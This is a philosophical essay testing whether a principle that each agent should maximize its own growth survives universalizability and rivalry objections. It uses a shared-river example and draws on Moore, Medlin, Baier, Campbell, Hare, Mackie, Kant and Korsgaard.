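# Universalizability and rivalry objections to self-expansion as a moral principle

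## What a principle of self-expansion says, and the objection to it

A self-expansion principle is the ethical claim that an agent ought to enlarge its own capacities, power or range of life as far as it can. Thinkers as different as seventeenth-century rational

ists and 1990s transhumanists have held something like it. It is appealing because most people think it good to learn more, be able to do more and live longer. The difficulty starts when many agents follow it at once, because land, energy and high office are scarce, and what one agent uses to grow is often unavailable to others.

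Critics raise two connected objections to the principle of self-expansion. The universalizability objection is that the principle cannot hold for every agent in relevantly similar circumstances, though a moral principle should. According to the rivalry objection, this is because agents who need the same scarce things and all try to grow without limit will get in one another's way. The strength of the objections depends on whose growth counts and what growth uses up.

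### What is supposed to grow

"Growth" here can mean an increase in at least four things. An agent's capacities are what it can do through its own skill, strength or understanding. Its power over the world is its ability to make things and other agents go as it wants, which can come from property and rank as well as skill. Its range of options is the number and variety of courses open to it. Intensity of life is harder to define. In *Beyond Obligation?*, a study of the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau, Ansell-Pearson (2015) explains it as a widening of activity in all its forms, including thought. An agent can gain in one of these while losing in another. For example, a farmer who sells half her land to pay for a degree in hydrology gains capacities but loses power over her valley.

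The principle's best-known sympathizers disagree about which of these is important. In the seventeenth century, Baruch Spinoza measured a person's virtue by the power to preserve his own being. Guyau, in *Outline of a Morality Without Obligation or Sanction*, took as his principle "the most intensive and extensive life possible". Nietzsche, in *Beyond Good and Evil*, held that life itself is will to power. The British idealist T. H. Green, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green*, identified the human good with self-realization, by which he meant perfecting our nature as moral agents. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess wanted a self that is "something expansive", but in a passage quoted in Drengson's *Communication Ecology of Arne Naess (1912-2009)* he denied that this meant maximizing "the coercive powers of the ego".

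The plainest modern statement comes from the philosopher Max More, then president of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) made "Boundless Expansion" the first principle. He called for more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, an unlimited lifespan, the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits to self-realization, and expansion into the universe "without end". He later renamed the principle "Perpetual Progress" because, as More (2000) explained on a mailing list, a number of people had taken the old name to mean that Extropians wanted to "pave over the universe". He still thought "expansion" the better word for progress along many paths at once, and he asked for suggestions on how to lose its "perhaps imperialist" overtones. Those readers had in effect raised the rivalry objection, since territory that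 one party takes over is no longer open to anyone else.

### One river, three versions

Ten farmers draw on a river that yields 100 units of water a season. Suppose water is the only thing limiting any farmer's growth, and more water always means more growth, up to the full 100 units.

One of them, Ada, adopts the individual version of the principle: "I ought to maximize my own growth." She aims to have the whole river. Her principle applies only to her, so it doesn't imply anything about what the other nine ought to do. She may well hope that they want little and don't know of her principle.

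The universal version is that each agent ought to maximize its own growth. Each of the ten farmers then has a target of 100 units, so the targets total 1,000 units from a river that carries 100. At most one farmer can reach the target, and then the other nine get nothing.

Under the total version, each agent ought to maximize the growth of all agents, added together. The ten farmers therefore share one aim, which is to divide the water in the way that produces the most total growth. The best division depends on how water turns into growth. Suppose each extra unit of water helps less than the last, so that a farmer's growth equals the square root of her water. Ten equal shares of 10 units give a total of about 31.6, while one farmer with the whole river would produce only 10, so the total version favours equal shares. Now suppose every unit helps as much as the last, and Ada's soil turns each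 unit of water into two units of growth while everyone else's turns it into one. Equal shares give 110, but giving Ada the whole river gives 200, so the total version requires the other nine to let her have it. The total version therefore settles who should give way, but sometimes on terms that nine of the ten farmers would find hard to accept.

A slogan such as "grow as far as you can" doesn't make clear which version the speaker means. More's text is also ambiguous. He defined Extropianism as the philosophy that seeks to increase extropy, his word for a measure of intelligence, energy, vitality and the like, which sounds like the total version. But the talk of self-actualization under "Boundless Expansion" sounds more like the universal version.

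### Aims that agents share and aims that they do not

The universal and total versions both apply to everyone, but they differ in whether they give everyone the same aim. Philosophers mark this difference with terms that Derek Parfit introduced in 1984. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, Parfit calls a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives all agents common aims and agent-relative if it gives different agents different aims.

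The same entry illustrates the distinction with a phone call. Suppose you have a reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. If the reason is only that the call would make someone happy, it is agent-neutral, and calling a stranger would be equally worthwhile if it gave as much happiness. If the reason depends on her being your friend, it is agent-relative, and someone who has never met her may not have it.

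In 1970, Thomas Nagel had already given a formal test for whether a reason is agent-relative. One writes the reason as a general principle about any person *p*, then looks at the part that describes what *p* is to promote. If *p* appears again in that part ("*p*'s friend", "*p*'s own welfare"), the reason is agent-relative. In the river example, *G*ᵢ is the growth of farmer *i*. The universal version is that, for every *i*, farmer *i* ought to maximize *G*ᵢ. The total version is that, for every *i*, farmer *i* ought to maximize *G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*₁₀. Only the first aim contains *i*, so the universal version is agent-relative and the total version is agent-neutral.

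People often confuse agent-neutrality with universality, and this leads to mistakes in arguments about self-expansion. In the thin sense that the encyclopedia entry calls highly uncontroversial, a judgment is universal if whoever makes it about one agent must also make it about any other agent in relevantly similar circumstances. Agent-relative principles can meet that condition. For example, "Every farmer ought to maximize her own growth" applies to all ten farmers in the same way.

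Under the thin condition, if Ada thinks she has a moral reason to take the river, and her neighbour Ben is in the same position in every way that matters, she has to grant that Ben has such a reason too. Unless she can point to a relevant difference between them, the individual version becomes the universal one.

### Rival, non-rival and positional goods

A good is rival if one agent's use of it leaves less for others. The economist Charles Jones gives the examples of irrigation water, a surgeon's skills and space on a highway. *Paul Romer* (Jones 2019), a review of Romer's work on economic growth, contrasts such goods with ideas, which are non-rival. Any number of people can use the Pythagorean theorem at once without using it up.

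Most real activities have both rival and non-rival parts. Jones retells one of Romer's favourite examples, oral rehydration therapy, in which a few minerals, salts and a little sugar, dissolved in water in the right proportions, save children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. The recipe is non-rival, so it can save any number of children every year, but the sugar in a particular glass is rival. Likewise, if Ada works out a better watering schedule, all ten farms on the river can use it at once and get more from every unit of water, but a unit that goes to her field still does not go to Ben's.

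Rivalry concerns who can use a thing and does not rule out growth in its supply. A reservoir might raise the river's yield from 100 units to 120, and all ten farmers could then have more than before. A fixed supply does not always produce a contest either. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, points out that the supply of air and seawater may ultimately be fixed, but that this has no economic importance as long as there is enough for everybody.

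Positional goods pose a harder problem. Philosophers now usually follow Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift in calling a good positional if its value to its holder depends on having more of it than others have. Their standard example is education. A degree helps an applicant get a job partly because other applicants lack one, and that advantage disappears if they all get one. Being the largest landowner in the valley is also positional, since giving each of the ten farmers five more hectares would not change their ranking.

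The term has other meanings, and Tyssedal's article is largely an attempt to sort them out. The economist Fred Hirsch coined it in 1976 and, on Tyssedal's reading, applied it to scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly so, such as Old Master paintings or a stretch of shore that gives access to the sea. People may want the shore simply to swim, not to outdo anyone. Robert Frank, whose usage prevails in economics, applies the term to goods whose value depends relatively heavily on how they compare with others of their kind. Tyssedal argues that Hirsch's idea is more basic. A person's rank in education or income often matters only because it decides who gets something in fixed supply. For example, when three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three best-qualified applicants. If Tyssedal is right, farmers with no interest in status can still end up competing over rank.

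### The objection in four steps

With these terms in hand, the objection to self-expansion can take the following form.

1. A moral principle holds for every agent.
2. Growth needs rival means.
3. Agents who all maximize their own growth therefore work against one another.
4. A principle that sets its followers against one another, and gives no ground for deciding who should give way, fails as a morality.

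The objection targets the universal version of self-expansion. Premise 1 only makes the objection apply to Ada, by denying her a moral principle that applies to her alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) discusses a close relative of self-expansion, ethical egoism, the view that I morally ought to do whatever maximizes my self-interest. The entry grants that ethical egoism is universalizable, because it prescribes the same thing to everyone in a relevantly similar situation. The universal version of self-expansion is universalizable for the same reason, so if it fails as a morality, something else must be wrong with it.

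A weak form of premise 2 is hard to deny, since even a scholar who wants only to understand more needs food, a room and some hours of a teacher's time. But the step to premise 3 requires the stronger claim that the rival means run short, and whether they do depends partly on the words "as far as it can". Suppose that each farmer aimed only at a decent level of growth and needed 8 units of water to reach it. The ten would use 80 units and leave 20 unused, without getting in one another's way. Egoists can also aim at a limited level; *Egoism* mentions a variant that requires only a certain level of welfare, though it adds that such variants are uncommon. But if each farmer must maximize growth, and more water always means more growth, no supply below 1,000 units will satisfy all ten, even if they bear one another no ill will.

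Premise 4 is the main moral claim in the argument, and it depends on a view of what morality is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists conditions that philosophers have proposed for counting as a moral theory, and two of them fit the river case closely. The first is that the theory must give a single, neutral ranking of actions for cases where interests conflict. The universal version gives ten separate rankings, each with a different farmer at the top. The second is that if I ought to do something, others have some reason not to prevent me. Under the universal version, Ada ought to open her sluice gate and Ben, downstream, ought to shut it if he can, and the fact that she ought to open it gives him no reason to hold back. Both conditions are contentious, and a defender of self-expansion may reject them.

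The objection fails against the total version at premise 3, because agents who share one aim have no reason to work against each other in pursuing it. But under this version Ada no longer has any special reason to favor her own growth. She may have to give her water to somebody with better soil, and it is doubtful whether a principle that can require this is still one of *self*-expansion.

### Which premise each reply denies

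Someone who keeps the individual version denies premise 1. Ada can insist that she is stating a policy for herself and has no view about Ben.

Several replies deny premise 2. More denied it outright, writing that "resource limits are not immutable". He expected market prices to encourage conservation, substitution and innovation, and migration into space to increase the supply of energy and materials immensely. Others hold that the growth worth having is in knowledge or skill, which draws mainly on non-rival goods. Spinoza and Green hold that real growth lies in goods that people can have in common.

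In the reply from cooperation, defenders of self-expansion accept that the means are rival but deny premise 3. Agents who want to grow may do better by trading, pooling their work and keeping agreements than by fighting over those means. The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic version of this argument when he claimed that self-interest leads people out of conflict and into peace under a common power.

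There are two ways to deny premise 4. Egoists may answer that morality need not provide a neutral ranking. They may also give up the word "moral" and fall back on rational egoism, a claim only about what each agent has most reason to do, which *Egoism* considers the neater reply. A more conciliatory answer is that the universal version is incomplete and needs a separate principle of fairness to divide the water. More's own list already leaned toward this answer, since it included a demand for tolerance and for cooperation with "all those who respect our rights" alongside boundless expansion.

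## Whether every agent can consistently be told to maximize its own growth

At a minimum, universalizability requires that someone be able to state the principle for every agent without contradicting herself. Critics have long argued that ethical egoism fails even this test. Most of their arguments date from the 1960s and 1970s, and Tilley (2023), in *On an Alleged Refutation of Ethical Egoism*, believes there has been a consensus for many years that they all failed. The same arguments can be made against self-expansion by replacing "self-interest" with "growth", but the change weakens some of them and gives others new force.

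### Moore and "my own good"

The oldest argument is in "Hedonism", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), where the English philosopher G. E. Moore asked what an egoist can mean by "my own good". He argued that a thing, or the possession of it, can be mine, but its goodness cannot. So if Ada calls her growth her own good, she can only mean that it is good, absolutely, that Ada should grow. In that case everyone has as much reason to aim at Ada's growth as she has, and the same is true of Ben's. Moore's egoist also holds that each person's happiness is the only thing worth pursuing for its own sake. This implies that many different things are each the only good thing there is, which Moore called "an absolute contradiction".

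Moore's objection does not depend on scarcity. Henry Sidgwick, whom Moore was attacking, had considered whether a God who rewarded duty might reconcile self-interest with the general happiness. Moore replied that no change in the facts can remove a contradiction. On this view, it would not help the ten farmers if their river carried 1,000 units, enough to meet every target at once.

The simplest reply is to state the principle without the phrase "my good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this reply to Sidgwick's usual wording. It is even easier to make for growth than for self-interest, because Ada's growth in the river example is a quantity, and "Ada ought to maximize Ada's growth" does not mention goodness. C. D. Broad replied in 1930 that equally pleasant states of mind may be equally good whoever has them, but that it may still be each person's proper business to look after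 only her own. Moore could not accept this, because he held that an action can be justified only by bringing about the greatest possible amount of absolute good. That theory is already agent-neutral, so Moore's argument has little force against someone who thinks that different agents have different aims.

Moore's argument is harder to answer if Ada explains why she ought to grow. If her reason is that intelligence and long life are good things, it is hard to see why Ben's intelligence and long life should give her no reason to act, and this moves her toward the total version. The encyclopedia finds a similar argument about pain plausible. I may have reason to relieve my pain because of how it feels, not because it is mine, and then I have reason to relieve yours too. This argument seems to apply fairly well to understanding but poorly to power over others, since few people think it good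 in itself that someone or other should command the valley. Someone who wants to maximize power can therefore avoid Moore's argument more easily, but has less to say about why anyone ought to have power.

### Medlin on wanting everyone to win

The philosopher Brian Medlin made a different argument in 1957. *Lecture Supplement on Medlin's "Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism"* (Hauptli, 2013) explains that Medlin thought people assert ultimate moral principles to express their own attitudes and produce similar attitudes in others, not to state facts. Two such principles cannot contradict each other as two statements can, but the attitudes behind them can be incompatible. A universal egoist who lives among Tom, Dick and Harry expresses the wish to come out on top himself, with no concern for the other three. He also expresses the wish that Tom come out on top, with no concern for anyone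 else, including the egoist, and he expresses the same kind of wish for Dick and for Harry. Medlin objected that people who adopt such a set of desires do not know what to do.

For the farmers, this set contains two separate clashes. Ada wants the whole river for herself and also wants Ben to have it, and she both cares and does not care about Ben's growth. The first clash depends on scarcity, since ten farmers could all reach their full growth if the river carried 1,000 units. In this respect Medlin's argument is weaker against growth than against the egoism he had in mind, because only one person can come out on top however plentiful resources are. The second clash remains at any level of supply.

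John Hospers replied in 1961 that the egoist can hope that each person *tries* to win, as an impartial spectator at a game might, without hoping that each person wins. Hospers admitted that this egoism is "somewhat diluted", but the dilution matters little to the self-expansionist, since her principle concerns what agents ought to do, not who should end up with the water. A more serious limitation is that Hospers's egoist enjoys a dangerous life and likes having opponents, whereas a farmer who simply wants to grow has no reason to hope that her neighbours will try hard.

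Ada can instead reject Medlin's view of moral language. If "Ben ought to take the water" means that Ben has most reason to take it, she can assert this without wanting him to have any.

### One office and one seat

In *The Moral Point of View* (1958), Kurt Baier imagined two candidates for the presidency of a country, each of whom would benefit from killing the other. A similar conflict arises in the valley if Ada and Ben both stand for water-master, the post that controls every sluice gate on the river. Nothing would increase either one's power more, so under the principle each ought to win the post and stop the other from winning it. Baier added the premise that it is wrong to prevent someone from doing what he ought to do. If Ada blocks Ben, then, her act is both right, because she ought to do it, and wrong, because it stops him from doing what he ought to do.

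A set of course notes titled *Baier* gives the usual answer, that Ada's act is right for Ada and wrong for Ben. Two people can each have a duty to thwart the other without contradiction. The notes also suggest a rejoinder, that morality may formally require an act that is right for the agent to be right for the person acted on as well. But the self-expansionist has little reason to accept this requirement, which comes close to denying that moral aims can be agent-relative.

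Baier later based his case on a different argument, in his chapter of *A Companion to Ethics*, edited by Singer (1993). His example is a man who stands to gain by killing his grandfather before the grandfather can change his will. An egoist principle can direct the grandson to kill and the grandfather to defend himself, but it cannot settle for both of them whose interest must give way. Baier thought people expect moral principles to settle this, and John Rawls similarly required principles of right to order conflicting claims. This is again the demand for a neutral ranking, which a consistent principle could fail to meet.

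In the encyclopedia's own, gentler example, A and B would each benefit from going to a hockey game, but only one seat is left. In the valley, the equivalent might be the last place on a hydrology course that Ada and Ben both need. One objection is that the principle recommends an impossible state of affairs, in which both of them have the place. The reply is that the principle doesn't rank states of affairs from a neutral standpoint. It implies that Ada ought to take the place and that Ben ought to take it, but it implies nothing about the value of their both having it.

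The other charge is that Ada claims that Ben ought to take the place while not wanting him to. Jesse Kalin, the best-known defender of egoism in this debate, answered with an example from chess. A player may see that her opponent ought to move his bishop and check her king, and still hope that he doesn't notice. This is convincing for chess, where "ought" means roughly "would be wise to". But as Tilley points out, Kalin defined egoism by what a person ought to do all things considered, whereas the usual definition concerns what a person *morally* ought to do. Kalin's reply therefore works if the principle is a claim about reasons. It is less clear that someone can make a moral judgment about what another person ought to do and calmly hope that he ignores it.

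### Campbell's argument and the climber

Tilley considers the most challenging of all these arguments to be one that Richmond Campbell published in 1972. It does not need Baier's premise that preventing a duty is wrong. Restated for growth, it runs:

1. There can be a situation in which, of the acts open to them, taking the post would do most for Ada's growth and preventing her from taking it would do most for Ben's.
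2. If the universal version is true, Ada ought to take the post in that situation and Ben ought to prevent her.
3. If Ada ought to take the post and Ben ought to prevent her, then it is logically possible that she takes it *and* he prevents her.
4. That is not logically possible.
5. So the universal version is false.

Premise 1 is true if even one contest over one rival good is possible. Premise 2 applies the principle and premise 4 is plain logic, so the argument's success depends on premise 3. Campbell thought premise 3 followed from a self-evident truth. It is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that each required act must be possible on its own, the familiar idea that people can only be obliged to do what they can do.

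Tilley argues against premise 3 with an example. If Mel climbs to a mountain peak, his proud mother will give two million dollars to good charities. Nell could stop him by taking essential gear from his backpack, and if she did, Mel's father, who worries about his safety, would give thirty million. Mel is going to try the climb, and he knows that Nell will not interfere. Given the acts open to each of them, Mel ought to climb and Nell ought to stop him. They cannot both do what they ought, yet utilitarians and people of ordinary common sense can accept both judgments, as egoists can, and if so, premise 3 is false.

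The larger donation gives Mel no reason to give up the climb, because the father will pay only if Nell prevents it. Another way to defend premise 3 is to limit it to cases where both agents try equally hard to do their duty, but Tilley adjusts the story to fit. Mel now reaches the top with a modest effort, and Nell's equally modest effort to stop him fails, though she would have succeeded had she tried harder. Some other repair might work, but it would need a very strong defence. With "growth" replaced by "total happiness", Campbell's argument would refute act utilitarianism, the view that one ought always to do whatever produces the most happiness overall. It would refute the total version of self-expansion in the same way.

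Tilley's reply succeeds, but the two cases still differ. A utilitarian Mel has nothing to regret if Nell does what she ought, because the charities are far better off, whereas Ada loses the post if Ben does what he ought, and under her principle she had every reason to fight for it.

In some situations, everyone even follows the universal version at once. Suppose all ten farmers open identical gates as wide as they will go, each draws 10 units, and none can get more. Each would have liked 100, but an agent is only required to grow as far as it can, and each has done so.

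### How much universalization asks

R. M. Hare, the philosopher most closely associated with universalizability, began from the minimal condition that like cases call for like judgments. In his chapter of the *Companion*, he argues that a speaker who breaks this condition contradicts herself. In a passage that *Hare's Error* quotes, he explained that a universal principle applies to everyone of some kind and contains no names of individuals. It may be as detailed as one likes. "Never kill people except in self-defense" is less general than "Never kill people", but just as universal. A universal principle may also refer to relations, as in "Everyone ought to look after his own mother in her old age", even though each person has only one mother. "Everyone ought to promote his own growth" is universal in the same way, but "Everyone ought to promote Ada's growth" is not, because it names an individual.

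Hare also held that moral judgments are prescriptive, which raises a further problem for Ada. On his account, anyone who sincerely accepts that another person ought to do something wills that the person do it. Kalin's chess player therefore has no moral counterpart. If Ada hopes Ben will stay away from the election, she doesn't really think he morally ought to win it. Her judgment must also cover the imaginary case in which she is in Ben's position and has his desires. Hare believed that anyone who imagines this fully will give Ben's preferences the same weight as her own and arrive at a form of utilitarianism.

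J. L. Mackie, in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), distinguished three stages that Hare's argument tends to conflate. The first stage rules out treating two people differently merely because they are different people. The universal version passes this test, but the individual version fails it when put forward as a moral principle.

The second stage requires her to imagine herself in other people's circumstances, with their strength, wealth and position, while keeping her own tastes and ideals. Her field is upstream, so she must ask whether she could accept the principle if her field were at the bottom of the valley. If one farmer can seize the whole river, she would have no water in nine of the ten positions, and most people who care about growth would reject the principle. Hospers's lover of danger might accept it, so whether the universal version passes this stage depends on who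 holds it.

At the third stage, she must also take on other people's tastes and ideals, and look for a principle acceptable from every point of view at once. The universal version fails this test. Suppose Ben wants a small orchard and long evenings with his children. A principle that obliges him to keep growing does not appeal to him, and he loses water to those who follow it. Egoism can accommodate Ben more easily, because on one common account a person's interest is whatever satisfies his desires. The total version also has trouble with Ben, since it counts growth whether or not anyone wants it.

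Philosophers dispute whether a moral principle has to pass the third stage. In *Reasoning towards utilitarianism*, Singer (1990) agrees with Mackie that analyzing the meanings of words cannot by itself force anyone to become a utilitarian, though he thinks Hare could use some of Mackie's arguments to reach utilitarianism. A self-expansionist who stops at the first stage makes no logical mistake, though she may be hard-hearted. Immanuel Kant's test of what an agent can will as a law for everyone is separate and more demanding.

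### A principle to keep quiet about

Medlin had another worry, which does not depend on his view of moral language. He asked why an egoist would urge other people to look after their own interests, when their doing so will harm hers. Suppose that Ada and her nine neighbours share 100 units of water. If the neighbours are content with 8 units each, they leave her 28. If she converts them all to egoism and they open their gates, she gets 10, which is 18 fewer.

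An egoist might answer that she enjoys preaching egoism enough to make up for the loss. According to Hauptli, Medlin found this reply very weak, because if she can spread the doctrine only in special circumstances, it is already turning into a policy for one person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that an ethical egoist is also unlikely to blame others for falling short of the principle, to justify herself to them by it, or to express resentment or forgiveness. Ada is unlikely to reproach Ben for taking too little water, and she can't reasonably resent him for taking a lot, since by her own principle he ought to. The encyclopedia says these problems may disqualify egoism as a moral theory but don't show it to be inconsistent. Hare also thought that universal judgments could go unspoken, since a person could judge what anyone in his position ought to do and still consider it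 impertinent to say so. Ada, though, keeps quiet because she would be worse off if people agreed with her.

Growth differs from most of what egoists pursue because some of its means are non-rival. Ada, for example, could copy any better ways to use water that her converts worked out. If growth is proportional to water, she breaks even once each of her 10 units does the work that 2.8 units did before. Max More could publish his principles without acting against them because he expected innovation to keep loosening the limits on resources. Someone whose growth consists in holding the valley's only powerful office can expect no such compensation for the added competition from converts.

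## Kant's universal law test applied to growth under scarcity

Ada has reason to keep quiet about her principle, because she would get less water if her neighbours adopted it. Kant thought wrongdoers are generally in this position. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), usually called the *Groundwork*, he observed that people who break a duty want the rule to keep binding everyone else while they make an exception for themselves. His formula of universal law rules out such exceptions by requiring people to act only on a maxim that they can, at the same time, will to become a universal law.

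A maxim is the policy on which someone actually acts. It states what the agent will do, in what circumstances and for what end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* sets out the test in four steps, following Onora O'Neill and John Rawls:

1. State your maxim.
2. Imagine it as a law of nature, so that everyone in those circumstances acts on it.
3. Ask whether you can even conceive of acting on your maxim in such a world.
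4. If you can, ask whether you could rationally will to do so.

A maxim that fails at step 3 involves a contradiction in conception, and everyone has a perfect duty not to act on it. A perfect duty allows no exceptions for inclination. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not get the money. A maxim that fails only at step 4 involves a contradiction in the will. A prosperous man who never helps anyone can conceive of a world of people like himself, but he can't will it, because he will sometimes need help. His duty to help is imperfect, which means he must help sometimes but has some choice about when and how much.

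Kant's test is more demanding than Hare's minimal condition, which only required Ada to judge Ben's case as she judges her own. She now has to imagine that Ben and the others open their gates too, and ask whether her plan still makes sense.

### Francis, Charles and Milan

Kant discussed rivalry directly in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He was surprised that intelligent people had called the desire for happiness a universal practical law merely because everyone has it. A universal law of nature normally makes things harmonious, he wrote, but this one would produce the extreme opposite. He compared it to a pledge that Francis I of France made about the Emperor Charles V, when both wanted Milan: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also".

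Francis and Charles each wanted Milan for himself. The pledge sounds like agreement because the word "Milan" describes both aims, but those aims were agent-relative and the city was a rival good. Kant explains that when people all pursue their private welfare, their wills do not all have the same object. Their wills may happen to fit together, but he thought an accidental fit was far from enough for a law.

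Scarcity was only part of Kant's case against self-love. He argued that even if all rational beings agreed about what pleased them and how to get it, their agreement would be contingent, whereas a moral law has to be necessary. On this view, a river of 1,000 units would end the farmers' quarrel without making "maximize your own growth" a moral law. This argument will persuade only readers who agree with Kant that moral laws cannot rest on experience. The Milan example doesn't depend on that belief, but on its own it shows only a conflict, and people can have conflicting aims without contradiction.

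Shortly before this passage, Kant tested the maxim "to increase my fortune by every safe means", which is closer to self-expansion. The man who holds it has been entrusted with a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. He asks whether there could be a law that everyone may deny a deposit that nobody can prove. Kant answered that such a law would destroy itself, because there would be no more deposits. The maxim fails because denying the deposit is one of the safe means it allows.

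### Growth as a duty

Kant considered developing one's talents an imperfect duty. Another example in the *Groundwork* is a man in comfortable circumstances who has a useful talent but would rather enjoy himself than develop it. He can conceive of a world in which everyone lives like this, but Kant says he cannot will it, because a rational being necessarily wills the development of his faculties, which serve him for all sorts of possible purposes.

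As Freyenhagen (2011) explains in *Empty, Useless, and Dangerous?*, Kant later named two ends that everyone is obliged to have: one's own perfection and the happiness of others. He left out the perfection of others because people perfect themselves by setting their own ends, which nobody can do for someone else. Ada can help put Ben in a position to grow, but she can't grow for him. This is a problem for the total version, which treats growth as something any agent can produce in any other.

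The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds Kant's argument about talents unconvincing as he states it. People have limited time and energy, so it's hard to see why reason would require them to develop every talent. In the encyclopedia's repaired version, everyone wills their own happiness, and happiness depends on developed talents, including other people's. For example, nobody can enjoy playing the piano unless someone has built pianos and written music. Whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means that are available, so nobody can rationally will a world in which no one develops any talents.

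Unlike the universal version, the repaired argument gives Ada a reason to want Ben to grow, but it supports only a modest amount of growth. On an analysis that the encyclopedia takes from Thomas Hill, perfect duties can require people always to do something to the fullest extent possible, whereas imperfect duties require it only sometimes and to some extent. The phrase "as far as it can" describes a perfect duty, and Kant's argument does not show that there is a perfect duty to grow.

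The duty also concerns talents, which are capacities. Kant was warier of power and riches, which he said inspire pride and often presumption in people without a good will. He held that even intelligence and courage can become extremely harmful in such people, and that coolness makes a villain far more dangerous. He therefore rejects growth by any means and growth without limit.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

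Philosophers disagree about what kind of contradiction a bad maxim is supposed to produce. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, distinguishes three readings of the contradiction in false promising. On the logical reading, universal false promising is inconceivable, because the practice of promising would die out and there would be no promises left to make. On the teleological reading, it conflicts with the natural purpose of promising, which is to create trust, or with a harmony of human purposes that needs such trust. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, a person who falsely promises to repay a loan defeats his own purpose, because he wills a world in which such a promise would not get him the money.

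Korsgaard's main argument for the practical reading comes from Kant's account of means and ends. Someone who wills an end, rather than merely wishing for it, sees himself as bringing it about and so also wills the means. If he also wills that the means be useless, he contradicts himself, in a sense that Kant already needed for ordinary practical reasoning. Stapleford (2007) replies in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. Korsgaard grants that the text contains language supporting all three readings and bases her case mainly on philosophical grounds.

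### Two maxims for the valley

The choice of reading affects the verdict on self-expansion. Ada might adopt the taking maxim, "I will take any resource that raises my capacities," or the sharing maxim, "I will develop my capacities by means that others can use as well."

On the logical reading, whether the taking maxim fails depends on how Ada takes things. If neighbours store water in her reservoir and she keeps it, the case is like Kant's deposit, because if everyone did this, nobody would store water with anyone else. But if she simply opens her gate, ten farmers could conceivably all do the same. Korsgaard contrasts conventional actions such as promising, which exist only while people generally follow the rules of a practice, with natural actions such as killing, which need only the laws of nature. The logical reading works well for conventional actions, but it gives little basis for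 condemning even murder. It therefore rules out taking that abuses an institution, but mostly not plain grabbing.

The teleological reading seems better suited to the problem. H. J. Paton, its main proponent, asked whether someone who aimed at a systematic harmony of human purposes could will the maxim as a law. Ten farmers who each try to get the whole river have conflicting purposes, so the taking maxim fails. Korsgaard objects that the agent may not care about that harmony, and Ada can answer that she never adopted it as a goal.

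The practical reading relies only on what Ada herself wants. Korsgaard's closest example is stealing. A thief wants to have a thing when he wants it, with some guarantee that it will stay his. If everyone stole what they wanted, nobody could have that guarantee. She applies the same reasoning, in what she calls a silly example, to a person who thinks of murdering a rival to get a job. If that were the standard way of getting jobs, anyone who held one would be a target. Both cases rest on a point she takes from John Stuart Mill, that goods are worth little to people who might lose them the next instant to "whoever was momentarily stronger".

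The taking maxim fails because Ada couldn't count on keeping the water long enough to grow if everyone acted on it. Growing takes time, and a field she floods in April is no use to her if Ben diverts the river in June, as he will under the universal law if he can. Growth depends on lasting possession more than most pleasures do, so in this respect the practical contradiction is clearer for self-expansion than for ordinary greed.

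The argument is weaker when someone who takes a resource can quickly turn it into something that nobody can take back. If Ada seizes the last place on a hydrology course, she has to hold it only until the course ends, and she then keeps what she has learned. Korsgaard admits a similar gap for killing out of revenge or hatred, where the killer wants an immediate result and does not need security afterwards.

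The sharing maxim passes on all three readings if the means are non-rival, as better watering schedules are. But even study uses up some rival goods, such as food. For the maxim to cover these, "means that others can use as well" has to mean something like "means used in amounts that leave others a fair share", and the test does not determine how large a fair share is.

### An agent that nobody can rob

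The practical contradiction depends on takers being unable to hold what they take. Suppose Ada owns the only dam on the river and has enough guards to keep the other nine farmers away from it. In a world where everyone takes whatever they can, she gets the river and keeps it. Korsgaard says the test rules out actions that work only because they are exceptional. Ada's taking works because she is strong, and it would work just as well if everyone else tried the same.

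One reply is that strength rarely lasts. Mill wrote of people who are *momentarily* stronger, and guards can change sides. That may be a good reason for caution, but it makes Ada's permission to take the river depend on a prediction of how long she will stay stronger.

Another reply is that growth depends on what other people produce. Korsgaard notes that cheating on an entrance examination could not be the standard way into a college, because the college would drop the examination. She adds that violence also often depends on some other method of reaching a goal. If everyone took whatever they could, few people would dig canals or train as engineers, since they could not expect to keep what they earned. Ada could hold the river and still lack most of what makes it useful. This reply works against any agent who needs what others produce, which includes every human being, but not against an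 agent that could supply everything for itself.

A self-sufficient agent might also pass step 4. Kant said that a man who refuses to help others can't will his maxim as a law because many cases might arise in which he would need their help. An agent that would never need help doesn't face this problem. Kantians can insist that a moral test should not give different results for agents of different strength, and Korsgaard herself wants to avoid a test that works differently for people with different desires. Mackie dealt with this problem by having people imagine themselves in one another's positions. The practical reading doesn't include that step, and adding it would make it a different test.

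Kant's formula of humanity deals with the strong agent more directly. It forbids treating the rational nature of any person merely as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a taxi driver, whom passengers may use for transport in a way he could agree to, such as by paying the agreed price. Ada could buy Ben's water on such terms, but she could not take it without them, however many guards she had. Korsgaard also turns to this formula for killings out of revenge or hatred. A critic of self-expansion who uses it is relying on the value of persons, and no longer on the idea that the strong agent's maxim defeats itself.

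### Harmless maxims that fail

Kant's test allows competition for rival goods but rules out methods that would wreck the competition if everyone used them. It would be too strict if it condemned every attempt to get something scarce. In a race, "I will win" cannot come true for all the runners, because only one can win. But "I will try to win by running as fast as I can" passes, since a race already involves everyone doing that. "I will trip the others" fails, because if all the runners did it, there would be no race to win.

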